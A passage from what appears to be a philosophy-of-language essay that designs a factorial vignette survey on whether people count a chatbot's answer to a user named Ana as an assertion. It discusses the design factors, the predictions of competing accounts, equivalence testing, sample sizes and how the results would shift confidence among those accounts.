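- **Inner states:** the program represents the museum's hours and aims to let Ana know them, or it produces likely words and has no aims.
- **Hearer's response:** Ana takes the answer as a claim, or as text that merely resembles an answer.
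- **Disclaimer:** a public notice says that the program puts nothing forward as true, or there is no notice.
- **Company:** a firm has undertaken to answer for what the program writes, or nobody has.

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 stories. *Access to Resources Shapes Maternal Decision Making* uses a design of this kind and explains that it lets researchers estimate the effects of several factors and of their combinations. Each participant would read one story, because someone who saw two that differed only in the notice could guess what the researchers were testing. All participants would also judge the museum clerk and the parrot, for comparison. Steiner, Atzmüller and Su (2016), in *Designing Valid and Reliable Vignette Experiments for Survey Research*, include such anchoring stories among the ways to improve an experiment.

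Participants would then answer four questions:

1. Did the program claim that the museum closes at six, partly claim it, or only display the words?
2. Would it make sense for Ana to ask the program, "How do you know?"
3. If the museum actually closes at five, is the program required to take its answer back?
4. Could Ana correctly tell Ben, "It said that the museum closes at six"?

The word "required" matters in the third question because "appropriate" would be too weak a test of commitment. It can be appropriate to correct even a misprinted sign. Kneer and Marsili describe a story in which Sally says that Joe might be in Boston, and George then learns that Joe is in Berkeley. Participants tended to agree that it would be appropriate for Sally to take back what she said, but not that she was required to.

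| Part of the study | Uptake account | Practice account | Speaker-state account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program aims to inform Ana | Little effect | Little effect | More people say "claimed" |
| Ana takes the answer as a claim | More people say "claimed" | Little effect | Little effect |
| A notice denies that answers are claims | Little effect if Ana's response stays the same | Fewer people say "claimed" | Little effect if the program's aims stay the same |
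| A company answers for the program | Little effect | More people say "claimed" | Little effect |
| Demands for reasons and retraction | Depend on Ana's response | Depend on the notice and the company | Depend on the program's aims |
| "It said that…" | Common in every version | Common in every version | Common in every version |

These predictions apply to simple versions of the accounts and assume that people's judgements follow the account in question. Butlin and Viebahn, for example, hold that losing credibility must be bad for an asserter, so a company's promise wouldn't be enough on their view. Participants might also think that the company, rather than the program, is making the claim, so researchers should ask who ought to give reasons and who ought to retract. The question about "said" is mainly a check, since someone who rejects even that description may be rejecting the whole story.

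The average effect of each condition wouldn't show whether people require two conditions together. Suppose 80% of people say "claimed" when the program aims to inform Ana and she takes its answer as a claim, but only 20% do when one or both conditions are missing. Each condition then adds 30 percentage points on average. Each would also add 30 points if 20% said "claimed" with neither condition, 50% with either one alone and 80% with both. In the first case most people seem to require both conditions, as a mixed theory might predict, while in the second each condition helps by itself. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to compare the combinations, which takes about four times as many people for the same margin of error.

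### Changing only one thing

Participants may read more into a change to a scenario than the researchers intended. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) reports that when an experimenter calls an imaginary country a democracy, participants also change their beliefs about where it is. Ana's story has the same problem. Participants who read that a company answers for the program may assume that it is more accurate or intelligent, and those assumptions could affect whether they say it "claimed" anything.

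Dafoe and colleagues recommend checking for this with placebo questions about features that the change shouldn't affect, such as how often the program is right. In their experiments, telling participants to consider the story in the abstract didn't help, and stating background details helped only with those details and closely related ones. Making the change a matter of chance within the story worked better. For example, the museum could toss a coin to decide whether to publish the notice, so that participants could infer nothing about the program from its presence.

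The program's inner states are the hardest to vary, because some participants will refuse to believe that a program aims at anything. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* compared presentations of language models as machines, tools and companions, and its results suggest that descriptions can change people's views at least somewhat. Researchers should ask whether participants accepted what the story said about the program. But they shouldn't simply drop those who didn't, because the remaining groups might then differ in their attitudes to AI as well as in the story they read.

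### How small is "little effect"?

Most of the predictions about single changes are that the change will make little difference, and a statistically insignificant result can't establish that. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) recommends deciding in advance how large a difference would have to be to matter, then testing whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction.

Suppose the researchers set the limit at 10 percentage points. If they compare "claimed" with all the other answers combined and people split about evenly, the standard deviation is about 50 points, so a difference of 10 points is 0.2 standard deviations. Lakens calculates that researchers need 429 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a difference that large when no difference exists. Each factor divides the sample in half, so 858 people, or about 54 per story, would be enough to test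 each of the four factors. With a limit of 5 points, the study would need 3,426 people.

By the 10-point standard, Kneer's two hotel receptionists count as equivalent when their statement was false, but not when it was accidentally true.

Predictions that something *will* have an effect also need a threshold. In a very large study, a rise of two points could be statistically significant without giving much support to any account. *Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* covers both equivalence tests and tests of whether an effect is large enough to matter. Experimental philosophers have often neglected this kind of planning. *Reporting in Experimental Philosophy* found that only 1% of 134 quantitative articles published between 2013 and 2016 included an advance estimate of how likely the study was to detect an effect.

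The researchers should also publish their predictions, thresholds and planned analysis before collecting data, ideally after defenders of each account have agreed to them. Kneer and Marsili complain that defenders of the knowledge rule counted disapproval of unlucky falsehoods as evidence for the rule, then said that the approval of such falsehoods found in later surveys fitted the rule too.

### Outside the story

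The study could make someone less confident that chatbots assert, even if most users call their answers claims. Suppose the program's aims turned out to matter a great deal and Ana's response hardly at all. If this moved her confidence in the three accounts to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the total after the favourable survey would be

0.1 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.395

instead of 0.51.

The results might also fit none of the accounts neatly. People might say "claimed" only when the program had aims, but think it fair to demand reasons from it either way. That could mean they recognise something close to assertion that doesn't require intentions. Almotahari discusses such a fallback under the name "quasi-assertion". A defender of chatbots could concede that assertion involves belief, decision and intention and that language models have none of these, but still hold that their outputs function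 similarly. The survey couldn't settle whether the word "assertion" should cover these outputs too.

Participants' answers also might not match what they do with a real chatbot. Treischl and Wolbring (2022), in *The Past, Present and Future of Factorial Survey Experiments*, list realism and the prediction of behaviour among the unresolved problems with such experiments. Some of the sixteen stories are strange, such as the one in which a program aims to inform Ana even though its notice says that it puts nothing forward as true. Researchers could compare the answers with records of how people challenge a real chatbot before and after its notice changes.

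The story would have supplied the program's aims, as with Kneer's hotel robot. If the study completely convinced someone that the speaker-state account was right, her total would fall to 0.2, and she would need evidence about the chatbot itself to change it further.
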